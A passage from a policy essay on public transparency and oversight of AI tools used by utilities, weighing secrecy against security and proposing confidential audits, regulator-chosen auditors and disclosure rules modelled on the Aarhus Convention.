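Even a perfect adoption survey would not measure oversight. Suppose 80 of 100 utilities use AI, 75 of those 80 say that a person makes the final decision, and 10 of those 75 have tested whether that person notices errors. Then 94 per cent of the utilities using AI would appear to keep a human in charge, but nobody would know whether the policy works at 65 of them. Surveys could address this gap by also asking for the date and results of the latest test.

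### What attackers could use

Utilities have reason to keep some of this information secret. If a register showed that a controller relied on a single level sensor in a particular tank, it would reveal a serious weakness both to residents and to anyone who wanted to empty the tank. Publishing the controller's exact limits might help an attacker choose false readings that a filter would accept. Details that are harmless separately can also become dangerous when combined.

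Secrecy can leave a weakness in place. Employees, suppliers and successful intruders may already know that a utility relies on a single sensor, while the residents who could press it to install a second one do not. A utility can also label a fact as sensitive because it is embarrassing. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the fact was really sensitive if the decision to withhold it were secret too.

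Much of what the public needs to know is of little use to an attacker, which limits the conflict between transparency and security. An attacker could not tell which sensor to tamper with from an overall rate of missed faults, the number of closed-loop systems in a state, or pressure figures for sufficiently large districts. Exemptions for all critical infrastructure, like those in the AI Act, therefore withhold more than security requires. The Aarhus Convention is a better model because it requires an authority to identify the harm disclosure would cause and release any information that would not cause it.

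Regulators or independent auditors could have confidential access to the information that really is dangerous to disclose. The AI Act already provides some of this access for high-risk systems. National authorities may inspect a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks are not enough. They must keep what they learn confidential. But tools outside the high-risk class are not covered by these rules either.

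Dutch procedural law allows a party, for weighty reasons, to show a document to the judges alone. If an authority did this with its whole model, the objectors could not examine it, which would bring back much of the inequality that the court tried to remove in the AERIUS case. An independent expert could reduce the problem by seeing the confidential material and running tests that both sides propose. For example, the hillside residents could ask for the pressure forecasts in their district without seeing a map of the pipes.

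The public also needs a way to tell whether a confidential inspection was thorough. An auditor whom the utility chooses and pays may hesitate to report bad news, so it would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and charge the utility. The auditor could publish the date, the kinds of fault tested, the number that operators caught and any deadline for repairs, while keeping the locations secret. If the audit found the single sensor, the regulator could require a second and publish the finding once it was installed.

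Such an arrangement needs regulators with enough specialists to read the reports. A twice-yearly inventory of hundreds of systems could easily go unchecked. New York's commission could start with the closed-loop systems and the warning tools that operators rely on most, and ask the utilities that use them for test results as well as descriptions.
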